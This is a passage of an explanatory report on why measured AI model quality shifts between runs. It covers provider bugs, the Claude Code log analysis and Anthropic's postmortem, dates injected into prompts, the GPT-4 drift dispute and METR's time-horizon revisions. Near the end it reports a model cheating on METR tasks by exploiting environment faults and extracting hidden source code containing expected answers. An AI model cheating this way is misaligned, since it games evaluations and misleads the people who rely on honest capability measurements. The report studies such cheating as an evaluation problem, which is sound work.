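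The second came from a configuration error on 25 August. It made some models occasionally give a high probability to a token that didn't belong, so a user who asked a question in English might see Thai characters in the reply. The error affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The third problem followed a rewrite of the code that chooses each token. Some parts of the calculation had used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they sometimes gave different results for which token was most probable. Engineers fixed the mismatch and removed a December 2024 workaround that they thought was no longer needed. The workaround had been hiding a separate fault that sometimes made a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens return completely wrong results. Anthropic confirmed that this fault affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and suspected that it affected two other models.

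Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed these bugs. Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted step may not spoil the final answer. The evaluations were noisy. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. The bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody connected them with a routine change in load balancing.

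The first bug would have been too small for most tests to detect anyway. Even if every misrouted request had failed, a system that normally scores 80% would have scored 79.4% in early August. By the formula for an unpaired comparison, detecting that drop would have taken about 62,000 questions per run. In the worst hour, about 180 questions would have been enough, but only if the test requests were routed the same way as customers' requests. An outside monitor that sent one request an hour would have had about a one-in-six chance of reaching a wrong server on any given day in early August.

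The average also hid how unevenly the fault affected users. The routing was "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, a user's next one tended to go there too. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted, and some had many. The users who complained and those who were satisfied could therefore both be right. Anthropic has since promised to run its quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

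### The Claude Code log analysis

Claude Code is software that lets a Claude model read files, edit code and run commands on a developer's computer. In early 2026 many users complained that it had become worse. The most detailed complaint was *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, by an engineer who posts as benvanik (2026) and who had Claude write an analysis of his own session logs. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* credits the analysis to Stella Laurenzo, AI director at the chipmaker AMD, who posted it on GitHub.

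The logs run from 30 January to 1 April 2026 and contain 17,871 thinking blocks (passages of reasoning the model produces before it acts) and 234,760 tool calls, such as reading, searching or editing a file. The main measure is the number of file reads per edit. A careful programmer reads a file and the code around it before changing anything, so a lower number suggests hastier work. The last column of the table is calculated from the other figures in the log analysis.

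| Period | Reads per edit | Edits to a file the model had not recently read | User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | Edits per day (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January to 12 February | 6.6 | 6.2% | 0.9 | 80 |
| 13 February to 7 March | 2.8 | 24.2% | 1.9 | 620 |
| 8 to 23 March | 2.0 | 33.7% | 5.9 | 930 |

According to the analysis, the median thinking block also shrank, from about 2,200 characters in early February to about 600 after 12 March. The logs were missing the thinking text from 1.5% of blocks on 5 March, 58% on 8 March and all of them from 12 March. The analysis concludes that the disappearance of the text "correlates precisely" with a loss of quality that users reported on 8 March, and that the model had begun to think less.

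### Anthropic's reply and postmortem

Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts as bcherny, replied on 6 April in a Hacker News discussion of the *Issue*. He said that Anthropic had hidden the thinking text only from the display and that this did not affect how much the model thought. He named two other changes that could have reduced thinking. Claude Opus 4.6 arrived on 9 February with "adaptive thinking", in which the model determines how long to reason. On 3 March, Claude Code's default effort setting changed from high to medium. Cherny described medium effort as the best trade-off between quality and speed for most users, who could change the setting back.

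Anthropic restored the higher default the next day. On 23 April it published *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which attributes the reported problems to three changes and dates the first to 4 March.

- **Lower default effort, 4 March to 7 April.** Anthropic's own tests had found slightly lower quality and much shorter waits, so it knew about the loss and accepted it. It now calls this "the wrong tradeoff".
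- **A bug that deleted reasoning, 26 March to 10 April.** When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. It cleared it at every later turn instead, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got through code review and several kinds of automated test because it appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle. Two unrelated internal experiments also made it hard to reproduce, and finding the cause took more than a week.
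- **A limit on length, 16 to 20 April.** A new line in the system prompt told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final replies to 100. Several weeks of internal tests found no regression. When Anthropic later removed lines of the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of them showed a 3% drop.

Anthropic does not say how many questions the 3% is based on or how many evaluations it ran. The drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so it is less likely to be due to chance, though the two models probably answered the same questions.

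Each change affected different users on different dates, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Anthropic said that none of them affected the API, the service through which developers send requests directly to the model. If so, a log-probability monitor there would not have detected them. Anthropic's claim is hard to check from outside, and Anthropic was not among the ten providers that Chauvin and colleagues monitored.

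### Which changes could explain the fall

The main comparison in the log analysis shows a drop from 6.6 reads per edit to 2.0. It ends on 23 March, before two of the three causes Anthropic identified took effect, so those two can't explain the drop.

| Change | Dates in 2026 | Could it explain the fall from 6.6 to 2.0? |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 with adaptive thinking | From 9 February | Possibly: the ratio fell from 5.2 to 2.8 the following week |
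| Medium effort as the default | 4 March to 7 April | Only the last part, from about 2.8 to 2.0 |
| Thinking text hidden from the logs | Phased in from 5 to 12 March | No: most of the fall came earlier |
| Bug that deleted reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | No: it began after the comparison ends |
| Limit on length | 16 to 20 April | No: it began after all the data end |
| More projects and parallel sessions | Growing from February to March | Possibly: edits per day rose more than sevenfold between the first two periods |

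More than four fifths of the fall had already happened in the period from 13 February to 7 March, and only the last four of those 23 days came after the switch to medium effort. Timing is also a problem for the conclusion about hidden thinking. By the analysis's own estimate, thinking had shrunk by 67% by late February, before Anthropic hid any of it, so hiding the text can't have caused most of the shrinkage, although it did make it harder for users to see.

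In his reply, Cherny offered two explanations for the drop, adaptive thinking and the change in effort. The analysis had dated the drop to late February, and the change in effort came in March, so only adaptive thinking came early enough to explain it.

He also suggested that Claude, when it analysed the logs, might have mistaken missing text for missing thought. This objection is weaker because the analysis estimated the length of hidden thinking from a signature that comes with each block. In the 7,146 blocks where the text was visible, the length of the signature and the length of the text had a correlation of 0.971. McCanna, in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, explains that the signature contains the model's reasoning in encrypted form, so its length is a sensible way to estimate the amount of thinking. But only Anthropic can decrypt the signature,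 and users couldn't tell whether its length changed because the model was thinking more or less or because Anthropic had changed how it builds signatures.

### The baseline, the workload and the counter

The baseline is short and covers little work. The analysis's percentages imply about 1,160 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the last. Claude had deleted most of the January logs, so the fortnight from 30 January stands in for everything that came before. That fortnight was also labelled "good" in hindsight, and the user had merged an exceptional 191,000 lines of code in a single weekend. Part of the later decline may therefore be regression to the mean.

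The weekly figures suggest that reads per edit depend heavily on the kind of work. The largest fall, from 21.8 to 6.3, happened between the last days of January and the first full week of February, before the new model and before any of Anthropic's three changes.

The work itself changed a great deal. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, and by early March he was running five to ten or more, across ten projects. The analysis counts 1,498 requests to the model in February and 119,341 in March, although he typed about the same number of prompts each month. The February count is probably incomplete, because he typed 5,608 prompts that month and each should have produced at least one request. Requests therefore probably grew less than eightyfold, but he says he scaled up on purpose.

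A change in the mix of work could lower the ratio by itself. Suppose, with invented figures, that sessions in unfamiliar code average 10 reads per edit and routine sessions average 1.5. If 60% of all edits come from unfamiliar code, the overall ratio is 6.6. If that share falls to 6%, the ratio falls to 2.0, even though the model works as before in both kinds of session. Delegation could also lower the ratio. About a quarter of the March requests came from subagents, which are extra copies of the agent that the main one starts for jobs such as research, so some of the reading may have happened separately from the edits it supported. Comparing sessions within one project, with the same model and effort setting, could have tested these explanations, but the analysis's tables group sessions only by date.

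Its most striking figure comes from a script, called a stop hook, that the user wrote to search each of the model's final messages for phrases such as "should I continue?" and "known limitation". When the script found one, it made the model keep working. It caught nothing before 8 March and 173 messages in the 17 days after. But the user wrote the script because of the problem, and he added each phrase after a particular incident, so the zero can't be used as a measurement of February. He could have measured February by running the finished list of phrases over that month's logs, although a list drawn from March's incidents would still be better at catching March's wording.

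The totals don't agree either, since the listed violations add up to 149 by category and 176 by date. Claude wrote the analysis, and nobody seems to have checked its sums.

User interruptions have a similar weakness as evidence. After 8 March the user stopped running many agents unattended and went back to supervising single sessions. People can interrupt an agent far more often when they are watching it, so closer supervision may explain part of the rise from 0.9 to 5.9 interruptions per 1,000 tool calls. Frustrated words also became more common in his prompts, but that could happen if his standards rose.

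The analysis also suggests that Anthropic was rationing thinking according to load, because the amount of thinking varied more from hour to hour after the text disappeared. Before that, the hour with the most thinking had 2.6 times as much as the hour with the least, and afterwards it had 8.8 times as much. The 8.8 figure depends on 1 a.m., which had only 13 thinking blocks. Without that hour and 6 a.m., which had 50 blocks, the later ratio is also 2.6.

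### What the log analysis got right

The user was right that Claude Code had changed in ways that mattered for his kind of work. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, and reversed this after users complained. The ratio's further fall from 2.8 to 2.0 fits that change if his sessions used the default setting, but the analysis doesn't record whether they did.

The last days of data are also consistent with the bug that deleted reasoning. From 24 March to 1 April, interruptions rose to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls, and visible self-corrections such as "oh wait" rose from 21.0 to 26.6. A model that loses its earlier reasoning would plausibly contradict itself more often. The bug was still active when Cherny replied on 6 April, and he didn't mention it. Fortune (2026) reported that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's response.

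InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the symptoms in the log analysis "align closely" with the three causes, but noted that Anthropic had not verified every claim. The dates support this for the lower effort setting and, in the final week, for the bug, but not for the length limit, which came two weeks after the last log entry.

The user also asked Anthropic to report how many thinking tokens each request used, which would have let customers check for themselves whether the model was reasoning less. He suggested monitoring signals such as his stop hook across all users as an early warning. Anthropic has promised broader evaluations for every change to the system prompt and more gradual releases for changes that might reduce quality. It also wants more of its staff to use the public version that customers use.

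The larger part of the fall, in February, still has no agreed explanation. On Hacker News, another user sent Cherny the records of five sessions, all at high effort. Cherny found that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts. He attributed this to adaptive thinking, the mode introduced with Opus 4.6, and suggested turning it off. The user turned it off and reported that the results were still poor. Anthropic did not list adaptive thinking among the causes in its April postmortem.

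## Prompts and dates that change between runs

Even if the airline's bot kept the same model, software and settings from March to June, its prompt could change every day, because many systems add the current date to the text the model reads before a customer's question. The airline did not write the line containing the date and may never see it.

### How the date gets into the prompt

A language model reads one continuous text, so code called a chat template joins the system prompt, the customer's message and any earlier replies. Developers publish the template alongside the model. Some templates add lines of their own. In *Apply chat template function strange behaviour*, the user rstaruch printed the finished prompt for one of Meta's Llama models. It had two lines above the system prompt that rstaruch had not written, one giving December 2023 as the end of the model's knowledge and one reading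 "Today Date: 26 Jul 2024". Meta replied that this was intentional.

A template update can also add such lines to an existing model's prompts. In *new tokenizer contains the cutoff date and today date by default*, the user yuchenlin compared prompts from before and after an update and found the two extra lines in the later ones. Tests run before and after that update would have sent different prompts to the same weights.

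The code in *chat template.jinja* puts a date in the prompt. It uses the caller's date if there is one, otherwise the date on the computer's clock, or 26 July 2024 if the software library that runs the template is too old to read the clock. Zahran and colleagues found a research paper whose code fixed the library at such a version. If the airline upgraded from such a version in April, the prompts in its March test would have carried the 2024 date and those in its June test would have carried the real one.

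Templates for different models also handle dates differently. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues list Llama 3.1 among the models that insert the current date automatically, but Zahran and colleagues found that its template inserts 26 July 2024 unless the caller supplies another date. The other five templates they studied insert the current date. Two of these put it in a default system message, so the date disappears when a developer supplies a system prompt.

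Providers can also add a date on their own servers. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, Willison (2025) asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API and got the right answer. He then added a system prompt telling the model to speak French and got the right date in French, so his prompt had not replaced the hidden one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also got the current date from Qwen3 through OpenRouter, with an empty system prompt and no internet access, although Qwen3's own template does not insert a date.

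### Every date in 2024

To measure the effect of the date, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues ran nine open-weight models on six sets of tasks, changing only the date in the system prompt to cover every day of 2024. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical answers. The researchers also had a model check every question, and it found none whose answer depends on the date.

On three multiple-choice exams, models scored an average of 2.5 percentage points higher with their best date than with their worst. The largest gap was 6.1 points, or 12 of the 198 questions on GPQA, a graduate-level science exam. Gaps were wider when the models wrote longer answers, where one changed word can alter everything after it. They averaged 7.8 points on school maths problems, with a maximum of 14.4, and 4.8 points on programming tasks. Asking for step-by-step reasoning on the multiple-choice questions widened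 the gaps for the one model tested that way. Showing the models five worked examples barely narrowed the gaps.

No date was good for every model. Across the 27 combinations of model and multiple-choice exam, accuracy had no consistent trend over the year. When a date raised one model's score above its yearly average, it also raised another model's 51% of the time, about what chance would give. The date mostly changed answers that the model was unsure of. Llama 3.1 8B gave its chosen answer an average probability of 42% on questions where the date changed the result and 84% on the others.

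The researchers also tested a GPT-5.1 snapshot on the three exams from 3 to 9 December 2025, at temperature zero. Its accuracy on GPQA varied by up to 4 points, or about eight questions, over the week. They ran each exam twice a day and got the same score both times, so run-to-run noise does not explain the variation. But OpenAI adds the date on its servers, so the researchers could not change the date without also waiting a day. They therefore could not distinguish the effect of the date from that of a server change during the week.

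### Why two points and fourteen points can both be right

Zahran and colleagues, who found the median churn of 6.6% cited earlier, reported much smaller changes in total scores. They tested six open models on four benchmarks, using nine dates between 2024 and 2026. Accuracy typically changed by 2.3 points between two of these dates, and the largest average change for any model and benchmark was 5.0 points. Moving the date forward by one day still flipped a median of 4.3% of items. A one-day change flipped about half as many items as a longer one for the two Llama models, and about as many for the other four.

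The 14-point figure is larger partly because it compares the best and worst dates in a year. If scores follow a bell curve, the highest and lowest of 365 scores lie about 5.9 standard deviations apart on average, while the scores on two random dates differ by 1.1. The best-to-worst gap over a year should therefore be about five times the gap between two ordinary dates. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues report a standard deviation across dates of about half a point, so two random dates would typically differ by 0.6 points, compared with a best-to-worst gap of 2.1 points over the year.

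The scores also rest on few questions. Zahran and colleagues used 96 per model and benchmark, so one question changes a score by just over a percentage point. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues seem to have used about 132 maths problems and 285 MMLU questions, although their appendix lists the full benchmarks of 1,319 and 14,042. The paper doesn't mention using subsets, but eight of its nine maths gaps are multiples of 1/132, and seven of its nine MMLU gaps are multiples of 1/285.

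Scores on small tests swing widely between dates even when the date changes answers only at random. With 96 questions and a churn of 6.6%, about six answers flip between two dates. If each flip is equally likely to go either way, most of them cancel, and the score moves by 2.1 points on average, close to the 2.3 that Zahran and colleagues observed. The table extends this calculation to other test sizes.

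| Questions in the test | Answers that flip between two dates | Average gap between two dates, in points | Expected best-to-worst gap over a year, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 6 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
| 132 | 9 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| 500 | 33 | 0.9 | 4.8 |
| 1,319 | 87 | 0.6 | 2.9 |

For 132 questions, the expected yearly gap is 9.3 points and the average in the maths test was 7.8, so the two studies are consistent. On a full set of 1,319 problems, the date would probably move the total much less, but it would still change which problems the model solved. For SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, the results on 20.5% of programming tasks changed between dates, while its score moved by only 3.5 points.

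A weak model can have low churn. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which measures sensitivity to prompt wording, notes that a question the model fails under every wording adds nothing to the measured variation. It also reports variation on only the questions that a model answers correctly under at least one wording.

### One run in March and one in June

Suppose the airline's bot flips 6.6% of its answers when the date changes. On 500 questions, the date alone would move the score by up to 2.3 points in either direction in 95% of comparisons. That could account for much of a three-point fall, but it isn't enough to explain a fall from 80% to 74%. For a model as sensitive as SmolLM3, which flipped 15.9% of items on average, the range would be 3.5 points in either direction.

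In a paired comparison, a changed date is more likely to hide a real loss than to create a false one, because the extra flips make McNemar's test less sensitive. In the earlier example with 35 flips, *z* was 2.5. If the changed date flipped another 33 answers, about evenly in both directions, *z* would fall to about 1.8 and the loss would no longer be significant.

False alarms are more likely when the tester leaves out error bars. A model running on the airline's own machine at temperature zero gives the same 500 answers however often the airline repeats the test that day, so its score seems to have no noise. The next day's score may be different, but same-day repeats can't reveal this because they all use the same date.

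The airline could remove the date or use the same one for both runs. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend removing only the date and keeping the rest of the template. Every score they obtained without a date fell within the range that the same model had produced over the year. But if customers' requests carry a date, removing it makes the test less like real use. Using the same date for both runs lets the airline reproduce each score exactly, but it does not make a comparison of two different models fair, because a date that happens to suit the old model may not suit the new one. Testing each version under the same ten dates and averaging the results would reduce the effect of luck.

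Developers who rent a model may be unable to do either. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a test in which a developer told four models to behave as though the date were 6 February 2026. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini models did so, but GPT-5 mini output 12 February, the date in OpenAI's hidden prompt, with the explanation that it was following the system message over the developer's. The test included only one reply from each model, so repeating it might give different results.

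That developer was testing an agent that schedules events, so the right answer depended on the date. Some of the airline's questions do too. If a stored question asks whether a customer can still cancel a 20 June flight, the correct answer in March may be wrong by the end of June. Such questions need a fixed date or an answer key that changes with the date, and averaging over dates won't help.

### The claim that GPT-4 wrote less in December

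In late 2023, ChatGPT users complained that GPT-4 had become lazy, giving short answers or telling them to fill in the rest. OpenAI said it had not updated the model since 11 November, according to Science Times (2023). Some users guessed that the model had learned from its training data that people slow down in December.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the idea by giving GPT-4 Turbo the same programming task with two system prompts, one that set the date in May and one in December. According to his post, which Willison reproduced, the 477 May replies averaged 4,298 characters and the 477 December replies averaged 4,086 (*p* ≈ 0.0000002). Because he used the same model and task for both months, this was a better test than comparing November's complaints with memories of the spring.

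Attempts to repeat it gave conflicting results. TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled* reported that others had reproduced the difference, but Ian Arawjo, an AI researcher, could not with 240 replies. He also objected that reply lengths do not follow the bell curve that Lynch's test assumes, but this objection is weak because with 477 replies in each group the test works even with a good deal of skew. His failed replication is stronger evidence. Lynch's figures imply a standard deviation of about 630 characters, so a test with 240 replies for each month would have had about a 95% chance of detecting an effect that size.

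Even if Lynch's difference was real, two months and one task can't establish a seasonal habit, since the later studies found that almost any change of date alters some replies. A proper test would need to cover all twelve months and many tasks. Zahran and colleagues found that the month affected outputs most for the two Llama models, with January standing out for one of them, while the year affected them most for Mistral's model. A reply that is 5% shorter is also very different from a refusal to finish the work. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* called the theory "not proven" at the time, which was fair.

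### Wording, formatting and the order of the answers

People also change prompts on purpose, such as by rewriting an instruction, laying out the question differently or reordering the answer choices. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared several such changes on Llama 3.1 8B and MMLU. They measured the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the scores divided by the average score. The last column converts it to percentage points, using the model's accuracy of about 67%.

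| What changed | Versions tried | Coefficient of variation | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Every date in 2024 | 0.78% | 0.52 |
| Wording of the system prompt | 6 | 0.78% | 0.52 |
| Order of the answer choices | 5 | 0.75% | 0.50 |
| Batch size | 8 | 0.61% | 0.41 |
| Number format | 3 | 0.52% | 0.35 |
| Type of processor | 3 | 0.48% | 0.32 |

The researchers conclude that the date matters more than batch size, number format or processor. The evidence for that ranking is weak. Three versions are very few for estimating a standard deviation, and if the scores are based on 285 questions, the top and bottom rows differ by about half a question. Zahran and colleagues found that changing the date by one day flips about as many items as changing the batch size. The date differs from the other factors mainly because it changes without anyone touching the setup.

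Other formatting changes have produced much larger effects. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Melanie Sclar and colleagues in which small formatting changes moved LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy by as much as 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points. These figures are also gaps between the best and worst formats, so they overstate the usual effect of a single change. Both models are now old.

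Part of the sensitivity may come from the grading. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve prompt templates, and traced much of the variation to rigid answer matching and to scoring methods that use the model's probabilities instead of its written answer. When a language model graded the answers instead, scores varied much less. Probability-based scoring may explain some of the date effect on multiple-choice exams, where Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used it. It can't explain the programming results, which they graded by running the code.

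A change of wording is also harder to treat as noise, because it can raise or lower many models' scores together. *FIN-bench-v2* (2025), a set of Finnish-language tests, uses five prompt variants for each task. Scores were often close across variants, but on a reading test the average over all the models ranged from about 37% with one variant to 57% with another. If the variants had helped some models and hurt others, as dates do, averaging over the models would have removed most of that spread.

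An airline that rewrote its test prompt in May therefore has to run the old and new wording on the same system and measure the difference, because wider error bars can't account for the change. It also has to do this when its system prompt changes, because even one added line can matter. A line about length caused a 3% drop for Claude Code on one of Anthropic's evaluations.

### What to record

Most testing software does not keep the information that would reveal these changes. Zahran and colleagues audited eleven widely used evaluation harnesses and leaderboards. None fixed the date in the prompt by default or recorded it in the results. A few can save the finished prompt, but usually only if the user turns this on. OpenCompass saves the prompt before the template is applied, so its log looks complete but lacks any date the template added. The date of the run is not a reliable substitute,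 because the prompt may contain a different one. Saved prompts from a leaderboard run on 27 September 2024 contained the date 26 July 2024.

Researchers seldom report the date either. Zahran and colleagues examined 16 conference papers that ran models whose templates insert the current date. None stated the date in its prompts, although 13 named the type of processor and 10 gave the temperature or said that the model always took the most probable token. Three had released code that could insert a fixed date, but the papers did not mention this.

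For each run, the airline should keep:

- the full text sent to the model for every question, after the template has run;
- the date in that text, and whether the airline, the computer's clock or the provider supplied it;
- the model snapshot and the versions of the template, the library and the harness;
- the temperature, random seed, limit on output length, batch size, number format and processor, as far as the airline knows them;
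- every answer, with the grader's decision on it.

The airline can't save hidden text that its provider adds. It can ask the model for the date, as Willison did, and record the time of each request. If a test runs past midnight, some of the 500 questions will have one date and the rest will have the next, so recording a single date for the whole test is not enough.

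## Tests, scoring rules and judges that change between runs

Even if the airline sends identical prompts in March and June, it might not be able to compare the two scores, because a score also depends on which questions it asks, what it counts as a right answer, and who or what does the marking. The best-known argument about an AI system getting worse was largely about the questions and the marking.

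### The dispute over GPT-4

In 2023 many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had got worse since its release, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm it. The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's March and June snapshots of the model. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. On 50 easy programming problems, the share of replies that ran and passed the tests without any editing fell from 52% to 10%.

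Those figures come from the revised paper. The first version used 500 numbers, all prime, so a model could score 100% by always answering yes. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed this out in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* and tested 500 composite numbers from the same range (1,000 to 20,000), leaving out any with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't spot a composite by a shortcut such as its last digit. The March snapshot called nearly every number prime, and the June snapshot called nearly every number composite. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that both snapshots were guessing, and that the switch from one guess to the other looked like a collapse only because every number in the original test was prime.

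In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues added 500 composites drawn at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. These were much easier to recognise than Narayanan and Kapoor's, because about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5, and only about one in twenty has no factor below 30. The March snapshot evidently used such clues, since it couldn't have scored 84% overall without recognising at least 68% of the composites. The conclusion therefore depends on which numbers are in the test.

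| Numbers in the test | March snapshot | June snapshot | Apparent conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | Nearly all right | 2.4% right | GPT-4 collapsed |
| The primes and 500 composites with no factor below 30 | About half right | About half right | Both versions guess |
| The primes and 500 composites from the whole range | 84.0% right | 51.1% right | GPT-4 lost a lot of accuracy |

The 2.4% follows from the revised paper's breakdown of the June answers.

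The finding that held up best is that the June snapshot stopped writing out its reasoning. The prompt told both versions to think step by step, but March's replies averaged 638 characters and June's averaged 4. Without that instruction, March scored 59.6% and June 51.0%, so most of the 33-point gap came from the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor had also found that June skipped the steps, but they thought this mattered little because March's were mostly for show. March would list the possible factors and then state that none of them divided the number, without doing any division.

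A second maths test in the revised paper makes this harder to accept. Each of 500 questions asked how many "happy" numbers lie in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.) When the prompt asked for steps, the March version gave the exact count 83.6% of the time and the June version 35.2%. The June version usually answered "one", so its score is roughly what guessing would achieve, and the March version must have been doing real arithmetic to score so much higher. When the prompt didn't ask for steps, the March version scored 27.0% and the June version 32.0%.

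The June snapshot was therefore no worse at this task when both versions answered directly, but much worse when a user asked for reasoning. Neither result shows how well it could have done if a prompt had got it to write out the steps. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that all the versions were "equally awful" looks too strong, but they were right that a change in behaviour, with no loss of capability, could explain the drop.

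### Correct code that counted as wrong

Narayanan and Kapoor also objected that the study hadn't checked whether the code was correct. The June snapshot had put formatting marks around its code, which make it display neatly on a web page but stop it from running as a program. In the revised paper, the researchers removed the extra text and ran the code again. The June snapshot then solved 70% of the problems and the March snapshot still solved 52%, a rise of 18 points where the original scoring had shown a fall of 42.

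The evidence for the rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall. The rise amounts to only nine more problems solved out of 50, and an unpaired comparison gives a *z* of 1.9, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The fall was also a real problem for some users, because the prompt had asked for only the code, and any software that ran GPT-4's replies unedited would have stopped working in June.

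Other tasks in the paper show how much a strict scoring rule can exaggerate a change. One instruction asked for the answer as "[yes]" or "[no]". The March snapshot followed it 99.5% of the time and the June snapshot 0.5%, because the June snapshot capitalised the first letter inside the brackets.

Changes in formatting can also make a system appear to improve. An agent that used GPT-4 to answer questions by searching Wikipedia scored 1.2% in March and 37.8% in June. The agent's software required replies in a particular format. In one case that the researchers examined, the March version had found the right answer, but the software couldn't read the reply and returned an error. At least part of the gain may therefore reflect better formatting rather than better research.

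### Measuring the same model with different tasks

METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, publishes a widely shared measure of progress called the time horizon. It gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long each one takes a skilled person. It then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

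In December 2025 METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 289 minutes. In January 2026 it replaced its suite of 170 tasks with one of 228 and estimated the same model's time horizon at 320 minutes (METR, 2026). The estimates for other models changed much more.

| Model | Old suite, minutes | New suite, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
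| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |

Most of the new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals, which were very wide (110 to 1,268 minutes for Opus 4.5). The GPT-4 version in the table is an exception, because its new estimate is below the 4.0 minutes where its old interval began. Comparing estimates from different suites can still mislead, even when the intervals overlap. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite and 1.5 times on the new one. Dividing Opus 4.5's new figure by GPT-5's old one gives 2.3, which is wrong for either suite.

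METR had also moved the tests to different software. Opus 4.5 scored 270 minutes on the old tasks with the new software, so the new software seems to have lowered its score slightly, and the new tasks seem to have raised it. Random variation between runs could explain part of both changes.

The new suite also made progress look faster. Estimates fell for older models and rose for recent ones, and the estimated doubling time of horizons for models since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. METR attributes this mainly to a different mix of task difficulty, which arose because it had no rigid rule for choosing tasks.

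### A mistake in the formula

A score can also change without anyone running the model again. On 3 March 2026 METR corrected its curve-fitting, which had included a penalty on *β* that made every curve a little too flat. The suite has few tasks long enough that a strong model fails them most of the time, so the point where its curve crosses 50% is poorly constrained, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. METR (2026) reports that the correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours, as first reported by the website Aigazine, to 11 hours 59 minutes.

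Even after the correction, a model's 50% horizon can fall when it passes more short tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very short tasks, and when METR changed the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on easy tasks flatten the curve, and without them it can be steeper and cross 50% at a shorter task length. A model that only fixed its careless mistakes could therefore appear to get worse, although its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times in five, would nearly double.

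METR tried several other reasonable curves, and some lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It thinks the choice of tasks adds more uncertainty than the choice of curve. By mid-2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* included a warning that the task suite couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

In November 2026 METR changed its test suite again, in an update that Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's own researchers scored them. A program can score the tasks in the earlier suite, so the scoring has changed as well as the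 tasks. A model's score on the new tasks can be compared with an older model's only if METR has run the older model on them too.

### What to do with answers obtained by cheating

In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on the suite that METR had introduced in January. It caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with its usual agent software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits faults in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways from the same runs.

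| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (the standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Depending on how cheating was scored, GPT-5.6 Sol was either no better than Opus 4.6's 12 hours or more than 20 times better. Each scoring rule has a bias. Counting cheating as failure penalises a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for tasks it never solved. Discarding the attempts removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. Based on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it judged that the model was not far beyond its competitors.

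Using the same rule for every model, as METR normally does, makes scores more comparable, but not fully comparable. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find suspicious runs, which people then review. If the search gets better between two models, the later model will fail more tasks under the same written rule. METR says that task wording and the prompts in the agent software can also affect how often a model cheats.

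### Two harnesses on the same day

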